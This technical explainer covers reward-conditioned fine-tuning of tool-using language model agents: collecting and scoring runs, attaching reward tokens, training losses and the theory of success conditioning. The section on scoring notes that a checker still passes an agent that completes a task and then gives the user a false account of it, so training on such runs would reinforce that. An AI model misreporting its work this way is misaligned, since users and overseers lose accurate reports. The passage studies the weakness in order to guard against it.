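# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning of tool-using language model agents: learning from successful and failed runs with reward tokens

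## Tool-using agents, failed runs and the idea of labelling them

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning trains a language model on both its successful and failed attempts at a task. Developers collect many attempts, add a reward token to each prompt to mark the attempt as a success or a failure, and train the model to reproduce them all. On new tasks, they put the success token in the prompt. The method appeals mainly to people who build agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, because agents fail often and every attempt uses computing time whether or not it succeeds.

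### A request, two runs and a score

A language model by itself only writes text. It acts by way of a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a function and supplies the function's arguments. Say a user asks an agent to move the file report.txt into the folder archive. The agent writes

`{"name": "mv", "args": {"source": "report.txt", "destination": "archive"}}`

and the software around the model runs the command (mv is the standard Unix command for moving a file). The software then returns the result as text, an observation, and the model continues from there with another message or another call.

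Such tasks can run over several turns. Once the report is in the archive, the user might ask for a list of the folder's contents, and the agent has to take everything before that request into account. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which combines reward conditioning with reinforcement learning, uses $h_t$ for the history up to turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's tool call at that turn. A run ends when the agent calls a closing function or reaches a limit on turns. The full record of a run, from the first request through every message, call and observation, is called a trajectory.

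Suppose on another attempt the agent calls cp, the copy command, with the same arguments. The command runs without error. The agent reports that the file is in the archive, which is true, and stops. But the original is still in its old folder, so the user has two copies of the file and the task is only half done. Except for the command name, the text of this run looks like that of a successful one.

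Telling the two runs apart is the job of a checker, a program that scores a finished trajectory, usually with a 1 or a 0. The checker in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues multiplies two such scores:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{state}} \cdot R_{\text{action}}$$

For $R_{\text{state}}$ it replays a reference solution and compares the resulting file system with the one the agent left behind. For $R_{\text{action}}$ it checks that every essential call of the reference solution appears, with the right parameters, somewhere in the trajectory $\tau$. The copying run scores 0 on both. An agent that copied the report and then deleted the original would leave the correct file system, but could still score 0 if the reference solution treats the move command as essential. Whether a trajectory counts as a failure therefore depends on the checker. For a coding agent the checker is typically a set of tests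 that the agent's patch must pass, and for a question-answering agent it is a comparison with a recorded answer. In each case the score applies to the whole run and doesn't show which step went wrong.

### Training on successes only

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to predict the text of given examples. A model's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the probability that it gives to each action in each situation, and SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make

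$$\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

as large as possible over a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of example trajectories. The observations stay in the history, but only the model's own text counts toward the sum. On the moving run, SFT raises the probability of writing mv after a request to move a file.

The examples are normally expert demonstrations, which are successful trajectories from a benchmark's reference solution, a person or a stronger model. To get them in bulk, developers let a model attempt each task several times, run the checker, keep the trajectories that score 1 and delete the rest. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, as widely used for code agents.

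Filtering out failed runs discards a lot of data. *Marathoner* (2026) ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). It kept 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 successful runs. Assuming one run per task and harness, that is 40,820 of 159,000 runs, so about three in four were discarded.

### Why more sampling does not cure the shortage

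An obvious response is to retry the failed tasks. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-3.5 on about 4,000 HotpotQA questions, which take several searches to answer. The first round solved 1,620 of them, or 41%. The second brought the total to 1,950 and the third to 2,120, gains of 8 and 4 percentage points. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in newly solved tasks with a much newer model, GLM-5.1, on 300 software issues. The table gives the number of tasks solved for the first time in each round.

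| Tasks | Source | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Wang and colleagues | 1,620 | 330 | 170 | – | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Wang and colleagues | 3,233 | 1,344 | 523 | – | – |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | Wang and colleagues | 871 | 135 | 64 | – | – |
| 300 software issues | Li and colleagues | 58.4 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

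Some decline in the number of newly solved tasks is inevitable. If task $i$ has the same chance $p_i$ of success on every independent attempt, the expected number of tasks first solved on attempt $k$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{k-1}$, which cannot rise with $k$. The speed of the decline indicates how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If all 300 software issues had been equally hard, a first yield of 58.4 would imply a second of about 47, but the actual second yield was 13.1. The set evidently contains some issues that the model solves early and many that it hardly ever solves, and extra attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

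Wang and colleagues extrapolate their HotpotQA series to further gains of 2%, 1% and so on, and conclude that the success rate would probably stay under 60% even with an infinite budget. Three points are weak evidence for this, particularly as each round also used a different sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The fractional figures from Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they average over every possible choice of attempts from the five on record. After all five attempts, 212 of the 300 issues remained unsolved. Repeated failures also tended to look alike. On issues that the model never solved, the sets of files it edited in any two attempts had a mean overlap of 0.841, where 1 means identical sets.

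The same pattern holds for a stronger model on a larger pool. Kimi K2.6 failed all five of its runs on 832 of the 2,401 Python tasks that Lv and colleagues gave it, and five more runs on each of those 832 tasks solved only a small portion of them. They infer that persistent failure reflects a missing capability more than bad luck. If so, the model has most to learn from the tasks with no successful trajectory, and rejection sampling removes those tasks.

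### What goes wrong with unmarked failures

If successes are scarce, a developer might train on failed runs too, but SFT teaches the model to imitate every example. If the training set holds the moving run and the copying run in equal numbers, the policy that fits the data best gives mv and cp a probability of one half each, because both runs begin with the same request. The trained agent then fails the task half the time.

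Experiments mostly support this worry. *AgentTuning* (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on filtered and unfiltered trajectories. The filtered model scored higher both on the kinds of task in the training data (1.96 against 1.34) and on other kinds (0.65 against 0.47). The damage was far worse in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), where the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks before further training, 0.421 after training on filtered trajectories and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones. Most of the drop was in coding. On SWE-Bench, which tests the repair of real software, the unfiltered version scored 0.090 and the filtered one 0.618, while on a customer-service benchmark they scored 0.568 and 0.632. However, Wang and colleagues found that even unmarked failures improved results when successes were few.

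The record may be mixed partly because a failed run contains a good deal of sound work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual reading of 20 trajectories, a small sample, in which mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps in unsuccessful ones. In the file task, for example, the agent may have found the report, confirmed that the archive folder exists and written its calls in valid format before it issued the wrong command. Deleting the trajectory loses these sound steps, but training on it unmarked includes the wrong command along with them.

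A third option is to label the runs. The developer adds a reward token, a token or short phrase indicating the outcome, to each trajectory's prompt. The moving run gets "high reward" and the copying run gets "low reward". Because the prompts now differ, the model can fit both runs without compromise, making mv likely after "high reward" and cp likely after "low reward". Both runs also train the model on the searching and formatting they share. At test time, the developer includes "high reward" in the prompt.

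### Where the idea came from

Conditioning on an outcome began before language model agents, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Standard methods learn to predict the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run, and then pick actions with a high predicted return. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. His system receives a command consisting of a desired reward and a time horizon, and outputs an action. Training needs no expert, because every past run, however poor, is a correct example of how to earn the reward it earned in the time it took.

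Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that with few enough situations, an agent could choose actions by counting. It would take all recorded stretches that started in the present situation and earned the desired reward in the desired time, then calculate what fraction began with each action. A neural network replaces the counting when situations are too many or too varied for exact matches. During a run, the algorithm subtracts each reward from the amount still to be earned and each step from the time left.

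In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) worked on the same idea concurrently but conditioned on reward alone, without a time horizon. They used either the return or the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from that state. They describe actions with mediocre returns as "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy. Conditioning on the advantage worked better, though a significant gap to the best reinforcement learning methods remained. They multiplied the target value into every intermediate layer of the network because the network could otherwise end up ignoring it.

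*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the architecture behind language models. Its model conditions on the return still to come, along with past states and actions, and a user can set that return to 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a small demonstration, the model was trained only on random walks on a graph, yet it produced shortest paths when prompted for the highest return. The paper also compared this method with imitating only the best-scoring part of the data, without conditioning. The imitation method scored higher on one simulated walking task, 80.9 to 74.0, and the two were close on most tasks. It was therefore unclear from early on whether conditioning on all runs, including failed ones, works better than filtering.

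In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) put these methods into one framework based on hindsight relabelling. A developer picks an outcome $\omega$ that a finished run reached, such as a return or a final state, and trains the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)$ on the run's actions $a_t$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The choice of $\omega$ mattered a good deal in their tests. Larger networks generally did better, which they attributed to the need to represent both good and poor behaviour.

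Text models were trained in a similar way. *CTRL* (2019) trained a language model on text that began with a control code, a label users could later choose to steer what the model wrote. The codes could easily express quality, though they did not have to. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) trained on both correct and incorrect contest programs and stated in each problem description which kind followed. During generation, the model was always prompted for a correct solution. According to the paper, the label made it possible to use data that "could otherwise mislead the model". Most of the C++ programs in the training set were incorrect, with only 27% correct.

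Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, conditioned on finer grades. They sorted a model's outputs by reward into equal groups, five in the experiment on toxic language, and gave each group its own token. They trained the model on all the groups, sampled new text with the highest-reward token, and repeated the process. The chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations of a prompt fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used only two tokens, good and bad, but labelled every sentence or line from the start of training. The resulting model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

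Korbak and colleagues also found that marking each segment worked substantially better than marking whole documents. Developers can rarely mark each step of a tool-using agent's run, because the checker gives one score for the entire run. The label "low reward" therefore applies to the sound steps of the copying run as well as the wrong one. This makes success with toxic sentences weak evidence about agents. Three questions need to be answered for agents separately. Do labelled failures produce a better agent than the successes alone? How many failures should a developer mix in for each success? Does the label steer the model at test time, so that the same agent moves the report under "high reward" and copies it under "low reward"? A yes to the first question would not guarantee a yes to the last, since an agent could benefit from the extra practice with tool calls even if the label had no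 effect on its choices.

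## How reward-token fine-tuning works, step by step

The first stage of RC-GRPO, by Zhong and colleagues, is a convenient worked example of reward-conditioned fine-tuning because it uses a small data set and only two reward tokens. The second stage trains the resulting model further with reinforcement learning.

### Collecting the runs

Zhong and colleagues took their tasks from a public tool-calling benchmark, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It tests function calls in several programming languages and includes multi-step tasks in which earlier calls affect the results of later ones. The multi-turn part has 800 tasks, 200 in each of four categories: ordinary tasks, tasks with a long context, tasks with a missing function and tasks with a missing parameter. The agent works in simulated services such as a file system, a social media account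 and a support desk.

The 800 successes are the benchmark's own reference solutions. For failures, Zhong and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, explore the tasks, and kept 800 failed runs. Qwen's mistakes included choosing the wrong tool, passing wrong parameters and stopping too early. Zhong and colleagues set aside 80 successes and 80 failures for testing, which left 720 of each, or 1,440 training examples.

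In this design, all the successes are benchmark answers and all the failures are Qwen's runs, so a model could fit the data partly by associating the high token with the style of the answer files and the low token with Qwen's style. The data of Wang and colleagues have less of this problem because GPT-3.5 produced both the successes and the failures, although its successes presumably come more often from easy questions.

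Some test tasks may have a close variant in the training data, which would inflate the test scores of every model trained on it. Zhong and colleagues say that they kept tasks with the same task number on the same side of the split, even when the tasks were in different categories. If every task number occurred once in each category, the four categories would then have equally many test tasks, but the reported counts are 18, 23, 17 and 22.

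### Scoring a run by hand

The reference solutions count as successes by definition, so only Qwen's runs need a checker. The score is again the product of two tests, one of the final state and one of the calls:

$$R_{\text{state}} = \mathbb{1}[S = S^*] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{action}} = \min_{g \in G}\ \max_{a \in A}\ m(a, g)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the state of the simulated services after the agent's run, and $S^*$ is their state after the reference solution. $A$ is the set of calls the agent made, and $G$ is the set of essential calls in the reference solution. The function $m(a, g)$ is 1 if the agent's call $a$ matches the reference call $g$ and 0 otherwise, so $R_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only when every essential call has a match. Two calls match if they name the same function and the agent's call has every parameter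 value of the reference call. The agent may add optional parameters, and the order of the calls doesn't matter.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to move report.csv into the folder /archive and delete temp.log. The reference solution has two calls, one for each part. Three possible runs score as follows.

| Calls in the run | $R_{\text{state}}$ | $R_{\text{action}}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
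| Delete temp.log, then move report.csv | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move report.csv, delete temp.log, then create a new temp.log | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move report.csv | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first run does everything in reverse order and still passes. The second makes both essential calls but then undoes one of them, so it passes the action test but fails the state test. The third leaves half the task undone and scores the same as a run that did nothing, because the product gives no credit for partial work.

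The checker misses many flaws in a run. An agent that lists the same directory ten times before moving the file still scores 1, because the extra calls change nothing. An agent that completes the task but then gives the user a false account of it also scores 1. This does no harm in Zhong and colleagues' data, where every success is a reference solution. But a developer who labels a model's own successful runs will attach the high token to runs with these flaws and train the model to repeat them.

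### Attaching the token and training

Once a run has a score, the developer adds the token to its prompt. In the format given in the appendix to RC-GRPO, the user's first message ends with a bracketed note that reads "Reward Goal:" followed by the high or low token. Qwen had no instruction to fail when it produced the failed runs, but in the training data each of them follows a prompt that seems to call for a low reward.

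Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(\tau,\, r) \in \mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, r)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ holds all the labelled trajectories, $r$ is the token attached to trajectory $\tau$, $T$ is the number of turns, and $a_t$ and $h_t$ are the action and history at turn $t$, as before. Apart from $r$ and the failures in $\mathcal{D}$, this is ordinary SFT, written as a quantity to minimise. An action usually consists of many text tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs, each conditional on everything before it.

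The model learns to use the label because doing so lowers the loss. Without a label, the best it can do is give mv and cp a probability of one half each when choosing the command in the moving and copying runs, for a total loss of $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. With labels, a model that gives a probability of 0.95 to mv after the high token and to cp after the low one has a total loss of about 0.10. The label does not affect the loss on the file name and the folder, which are the same in both runs. The model therefore learns to use the label only from the places where successful and failed runs differ, and these may be a small part of the text.

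The loss also does not penalise an action for being bad. The failed run raises the probability of cp after the low token but does not lower it after the high token. Only the successful examples do that, by raising the probability of mv. Because the model uses the same parameters for both tokens, some of what it learns from failures can carry over to its behaviour after the high token, especially early in training, before it has learned to distinguish the two tokens.

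As in ordinary SFT, the sum covers only what the agent writes. The reward token, requests and tool results serve as context, so they influence the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to produce them. Wang and colleagues also limit the loss to the agent's own text, as does *WEFT* (2026) in reinforcement learning for tool use, where the loss excludes prompts, tool observations and the formatting text that a chat template inserts. For an agent, excluding tool results matters most, because a model trained on them would be learning to write a command's output itself, when that output should come from the software.

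Some methods do train the model to predict the label. Korbak and colleagues put their good and bad tokens in the training text like any other words, so their model could produce the labels itself, and they had to set the bad token's probability to zero when generating text. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attached quality labels to documents throughout a language model's training. It included the labels in the loss during pretraining, but in fine-tuning it put them in the system message, which the loss excludes.

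Zhong and colleagues trained the reward-conditioned model for five passes over the 1,440 examples in batches of 16, or 450 updates. They trained the plain SFT model for two passes over the 720 successes, or 90 updates. Any difference between the two models could be partly due to the three extra passes over each reference solution, and not only to the failures and the labels.

### Prompting for success

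At test time, the developer adds the high token to every task, in the same form and position as in training. Wang and colleagues likewise use only their positive instruction. In training the token recorded a run's actual score, but at test time the run has not been scored yet, and the prompt contains "high reward" even when the agent goes on to fail the task.

A prompt that asks for good work might also improve an ordinary model, so Cui and colleagues gave their unlabelled baseline the same choice of quality prefixes as the model trained on them, plus the option of no prefix. A gain over that baseline can't come from the wording of the prompt alone.

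An agent that has seen a reward token in every training prompt may also do worse without one, because such a prompt is unfamiliar. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences without a token, and found that this slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss in the quality they were training for. The same precaution would be useful for agents, particularly if the developer wants to compare how the agent behaves with and without the token.

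### A new token or a plain sentence

The label can be a new special token, as in RC-GRPO, or ordinary language. Wang and colleagues add a sentence to each question asking for a solution that answers it "correctly" or "incorrectly". Cui and colleagues use short bracketed words such as "high" and "medium-low", written as normal text so that the vocabulary stays the same.

The difference lies in what the model knows about the label before training starts. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it reads text as a sequence of these vectors. The embeddings for "incorrectly" reflect the many contexts in which the model met the word during pretraining. A new special token gets a new row in the table, and the row carries no meaning until training adjusts it. Calling the token "high reward" doesn't help, since the model sees only the vector and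 never the name. (If the developer forgets to register the token in the vocabulary, the software splits its name into familiar pieces, and the label becomes ordinary text after all.)

The new row needs initial values, and the obvious choices have drawbacks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving two models new formatting tokens, including one for tool calls, with random embeddings. The smaller model trained without trouble, but the larger one became unstable. Korbak and colleagues instead started their two labels at the average of all existing embeddings, plus a little noise. Even so, when they introduced the labels in fine-tuning, both the model's general ability and the quality they were training for dropped noticeably over the first 100 million tokens of text. According to *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026),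 starting every new token at the average also erases the differences between them. This is a problem for reward tokens, whose only purpose is to distinguish high reward from low.

Agent data sets provide little training to correct a poorly initialized new token. Zhong and colleagues made five passes over their data, which would total 100 million tokens only if the average trajectory were nearly 14,000 tokens long. The comparison with Korbak and colleagues is rough, since they used a far smaller model and labelled every sentence or line, but it suggests that new tokens should be initialized with some care.

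A compromise is to give the new token the average embedding of words that describe it. *BioMatrix* (2026), a model of molecules and proteins, does this for the tokens that mark where a structure begins and ends, using short phrases that describe this role. A high-reward token could start the same way from a phrase like "this run completed the task". The Laguna developers averaged the embeddings of the pieces of each token's name, then trained only the model's input embeddings and output layer for 100 warm-up steps. This gave them the most stable training and the fewest formatting errors in tool calls.

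It isn't clear how much the labels' initial meaning matters after training. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models with different pairs of labels and comparing their average scores on math problems.

| Label on successes | Label on failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random string | Another random string | 64.04 |
| Good | Bad | 63.91 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 63.55 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 63.33 |
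| A | B | 63.15 |

The scores differ by less than one point, even when they include the model that learned to associate "incorrect" with successful runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels help by separating the two groups, regardless of their wording. That fits the results, but they had thousands of mathematics examples from which a model could learn a new meaning for a word. A sentence that accurately describes the outcome may still work better when a developer has only a few hundred runs.

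Using a sentence as the reward label, rather than a special token, requires no change to the model's vocabulary, so it works with fine-tuning services that don't allow such changes. But a user might write something that resembles the failure label, for instance when asking for an example of an incorrect solution. Software can easily remove a special token from user input, which makes accidental or deliberate use of the failure label less likely.

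### Two levels or several

A checker that gives only 1 or 0 supports two labels, so using more labels requires a finer measure of quality. On HotpotQA, Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the recorded one. In one version of their method, runs with a perfect F1 score counted as successes, and failures got one of two instructions depending on whether they scored below or above 0.4. This let the agent distinguish a near miss from an entirely wrong answer.

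Where no such score exists, a second model can act as judge. Cui and colleagues had one rate each document on five criteria, including expertise and factual accuracy, and turned the overall score into one of five levels. This works poorly on carefully selected data, where nearly everything gets a similar score. For those data sets they asked the judge which of two examples would be more useful for training, and put each example through seven such comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each example $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

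$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

and divided the range of strengths into five levels by hand. A developer could rank failed agent runs in the same way, though the judge's preferences would then enter the labels alongside the checker's verdict. Finer levels also leave fewer examples for each. If Zhong and colleagues had divided their 1,440 training runs evenly among five levels, each token would have had 288 runs.

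At the far end of this scale, the label can be a written critique. Cui and colleagues tried critiques of one or two sentences in general language model training, not with agents, and found them 2.6 points better on average than the other forms of feedback. Critiques complicate the last step of the procedure, because at test time the favourable critique has to be written before there is any work to assess. Cui and colleagues had a language model write it from examples in the training data.

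### The whole run or a single step

The checker's score is enough to label a whole run. Labeling each step separately keeps the low token off sound steps, but it requires a judge that can find the mistake. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an expert model that had access to the reference actions and evaluation criteria, which the agent could not see. When they withheld this information from the expert, the success rates of the three agents trained on its feedback fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points on customer-service tasks. Good step labels therefore seem to require much more knowledge of the task than a pass-or-fail score provides.

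Zeng and colleagues also put the label after the action rather than before it. When the expert judges an action to be wrong, they keep it in the context and add a fixed user message saying that it was incorrect and asking for an explanation and a better action. The agent trains only on that explanation and the corrected action. It is not trained to produce the wrong action, whereas an agent trained with reward tokens learns to reproduce failed actions when the low token is present. At test time, Zeng and colleagues add no message.

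### Once, or before every turn

The last choice is where to put the reward token in the trajectory, and the description of RC-GRPO is inconsistent on this point. Zhong and colleagues say in the main text that they put the token before each of the assistant's turns, but in the appendix they say they add it once, to the first user message. They also say in one passage that the fine-tuning data combine all of a task's requests into a single message with numbered steps, and in another that the requests arrive as separate turns. If the requests are separate, a single token at the start would come before the user has made the later ones.

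Repeating the token keeps it close to each decision but adds no information, because the checker gives one score at the end and the reward still to come is the same at every turn. In the settings of Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, the target shrinks as the agent collects rewards. After a dozen tool calls, a token that appears only in the first message may be thousands of tokens back, behind long directory listings and error messages, and a small model may give it less weight. This would need to be tested, so a team repeating the experiment would do well to try both layouts.

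The choice also affects the software that runs the agent. A token in the first message stays in the history unless the software shortens old messages to save space. A token before every turn has to be inserted by the software each time. If the token appears before every turn in training but only once at test time, the agent will make most of its decisions in a format it wasn't trained on.

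## Theory: what conditioning on success computes

A model trained with reward tokens learns two distributions over actions, one for each token. If the data were unlimited and the model could fit any distribution, Bayes' rule would give both exactly. Although real training falls short of this ideal, it shows how much a developer can expect from the high-reward token and what the failed runs could add to it.

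### Two policies from one set of runs

Let $\pi_0$ be the data-collecting policy, the one that produced the runs. For a history $h$ and a possible next action $a$, let $Q(h,a)$ be the chance that the run succeeds if the agent takes action $a$ and then carries on as $\pi_0$ would. The chance of success before the agent has chosen is the average of these values:

$$V(h) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid h)\, Q(h,a)$$

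The success-conditioned policy $\pi_+$ is the distribution of actions that $\pi_0$ took in those of its runs that succeeded. By Bayes' rule it equals the old probability of the action, times the chance of success given that action, divided by the overall chance of success. The failure-conditioned policy $\pi_-$ has the same form with the chances of failure:

$$\pi_+(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid h)\, Q(h,a)}{V(h)} \qquad\qquad \pi_-(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid h)\,(1 - Q(h,a))}{1 - V(h)}$$

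Sarangi and Sinha (2026) derive both formulas in *Learning from Failures* and show that each policy minimises the next-action loss on its own set of runs. A perfectly trained model therefore follows $\pi_+$ after the high token and $\pi_-$ after the low one.

Take the agent that has to move a report, and suppose that it tries mv and cp equally often. The checker looks only at the final files, and chance decides what happens after the call. One move in ten fails because another program has locked the file. One copy in ten succeeds because a clean-up script happens to delete the original. A hundred runs would come out like this:

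| Call | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| mv | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| cp | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Of the 50 successful runs, 45 used mv, so the success-conditioned policy picks mv 90% of the time and cp 10%. Its success rate is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, up from 0.50. The failure-conditioned policy does the reverse and succeeds 18% of the time. Zhong and colleagues rely on such a gap in success rate between the tokens to keep rewards varied during reinforcement learning.

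When given the high-reward token, the agent still copies the file in one run out of ten. An agent that always used mv would succeed 90% of the time, but conditioning on success imitates the mix of actions in the successful runs rather than picking the best action.

### How far the policy moves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that $\pi_+$ is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that look for the policy with the largest predicted improvement within a set distance of the current one, because the predictions become unreliable further away. Usually the developer chooses the maximum distance. In success conditioning the data fix it, and the measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence:

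$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid h) - \pi_0(a \mid h))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid h)}$$

The maximum distance depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the chance of success varies with the choice of action:

$$I(h) = \left( \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(h,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(h,a)} \right)^2$$

with actions drawn from $\pi_0$. Russo shows that at every history, the action-influence equals the distance that the policy moves. Both also equal the relative gain in success from choosing one action with $\pi_+$ and then continuing with $\pi_0$. In the file example, the three calculations are

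$$\frac{0.82 - 0.50}{0.50} = 0.64 \qquad \frac{0.4^2}{0.5} + \frac{(-0.4)^2}{0.5} = 0.64 \qquad \left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

for the relative gain, the distance and the action-influence.

When the choice of action matters little, conditioning on success barely changes the policy. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options, where one succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The old policy picks them equally often. The success-conditioned policy picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is 1% of what the agent would gain by always choosing the better option.

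The policy is also slow to adopt good actions that it rarely tried. Suppose one action always succeeds but $\pi_0$ takes it only 1% of the time, and every other action succeeds 10% of the time. Conditioning raises the probability of the good action to only about 9%, and the success rate rises from 10.9% to 18.3%. An action that $\pi_0$ never took keeps a probability of zero. If no run succeeds from a history $h$, $V(h)$ is zero and the formula for $\pi_+$ is undefined. The 212 software issues that GLM-5.1 failed to solve in five attempts may include many such cases.

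Developers can use the identity as a diagnostic that requires no new runs or scores. They run the old and new models on the steps of held-out successful runs and measure the distance between the two models' full distributions over next actions at each step. They then sum the distances within each run and average the sums across runs. If the result is close to zero, the theory predicts a gain close to zero. A large distance is harder to interpret, because a fine-tuned model may also have changed for reasons unrelated to success, such as overfitting. Russo leaves open how well the diagnostic works in realistic training.

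### Runs with many steps

The identity concerns a single action, whereas an agent with the high token uses $\pi_+$ at every step. Russo shows that the gain is then at least as large. Using $\pi_+$ for the first action and $\pi_0$ afterwards can't lower the chance of success. Nor can extending $\pi_+$ to the second action, then the third, and so on to the end of the run. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. (Russo's statement of this result says that the overall rate strictly rises, but the proof only shows that it doesn't fall, and it stays the same if no choice has any influence.)

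The gain can be much larger than the action-influence at the start. Suppose a task needs two correct calls in a row and $\pi_0$ gets each one right half the time, for a success rate of 25%. Correcting only the first call raises the rate to 50%, a relative gain of 1, which is the action-influence of that call. Conditioning on success corrects both calls and raises the rate to 100%, a relative gain of 3.

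The same happens in any environment where identical calls always produce identical results and the checker always gives identical runs the same score. In such an environment, an agent that exactly follows $\pi_+$ reproduces the successful runs in their original proportions, so it never fails on a task that $\pi_0$ has some chance of solving. This guarantee is less useful than it seems, because a lookup table of successful runs would do just as well on the training tasks. Long histories of tool calls and results hardly ever repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and on new tasks it can rely only on this generalisation.

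Russo gives one result for a model that only approximates $\pi_+$. In a deterministic environment, the model's success rate differs from that of $\pi_+$ by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the model's expected loss per successful run minus the lowest possible loss. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, the bound allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. A $\Delta$ of 0.02 averages only 0.00001 per token over a run in which the agent writes 2,000 tokens.

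### Repeating the procedure

A developer can collect new runs with the high token, label them and train again, as Lu and colleagues did with text. In the file example, exact conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 82% in the first round, 89.0% in the second and 89.9% in the third. When the options are nearly tied, as in Russo's example, the agent needs 110 rounds before it picks the better one 90% of the time.

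Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions the success rate converges to that of the best policy restricted to actions that the first policy already took. They credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier convergence proof for reward-weighted regression, a method with the same update. New in their paper are explicit limits on the number of rounds. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate is at most

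$$\min\left\{ \frac{1}{\log E} \log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\ \ \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon} \right\}$$

where $D$ is the initial probability of the best action and $E$ is the ratio of the best action's success rate to that of the second best. For the near-tied options and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the limit is 346 rounds, about three times the 110 that the agent needs.

For multi-step problems where later rewards count for less, the limit grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ is at least 1 and can be arbitrarily large. Standard planning methods such as value iteration need only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. Brun and Sun accept that their limits imply slower convergence, though these are worst cases and typical problems may converge faster. They also see an advantage in slow convergence, because the agent can keep sampling every action the first policy took. Pass-or-fail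 agent tasks usually have many steps and don't discount later rewards, so neither limit covers them, although the convergence theorem can.

All these results assume that each round computes $\pi_+$ exactly. With a few hundred runs, a good but rare action may not appear in any successful run, and the trained model may then stop trying it. Russo warns that progress could stall in this way because the method does not force exploration. Russo also shows that if the developer collects fresh runs after every gradient step on the successes, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the step size.

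### What failed runs can add

The theorems so far concern only the successes. To see where failures come in, split the training loss by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{successes}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, \text{high}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{failures}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, \text{low})$$

The first sum is ordinary SFT on the successes, with a constant token in the prompt. A model with unlimited capacity can minimise the two sums separately. With unlimited data as well, its high-token policy is exactly the policy that it would have learned from the successes alone. Neither the number nor the quality of the failures makes any difference. (Contrastive losses, which push the probabilities of successful and failed actions apart, have a different optimum and don't share this limit.)

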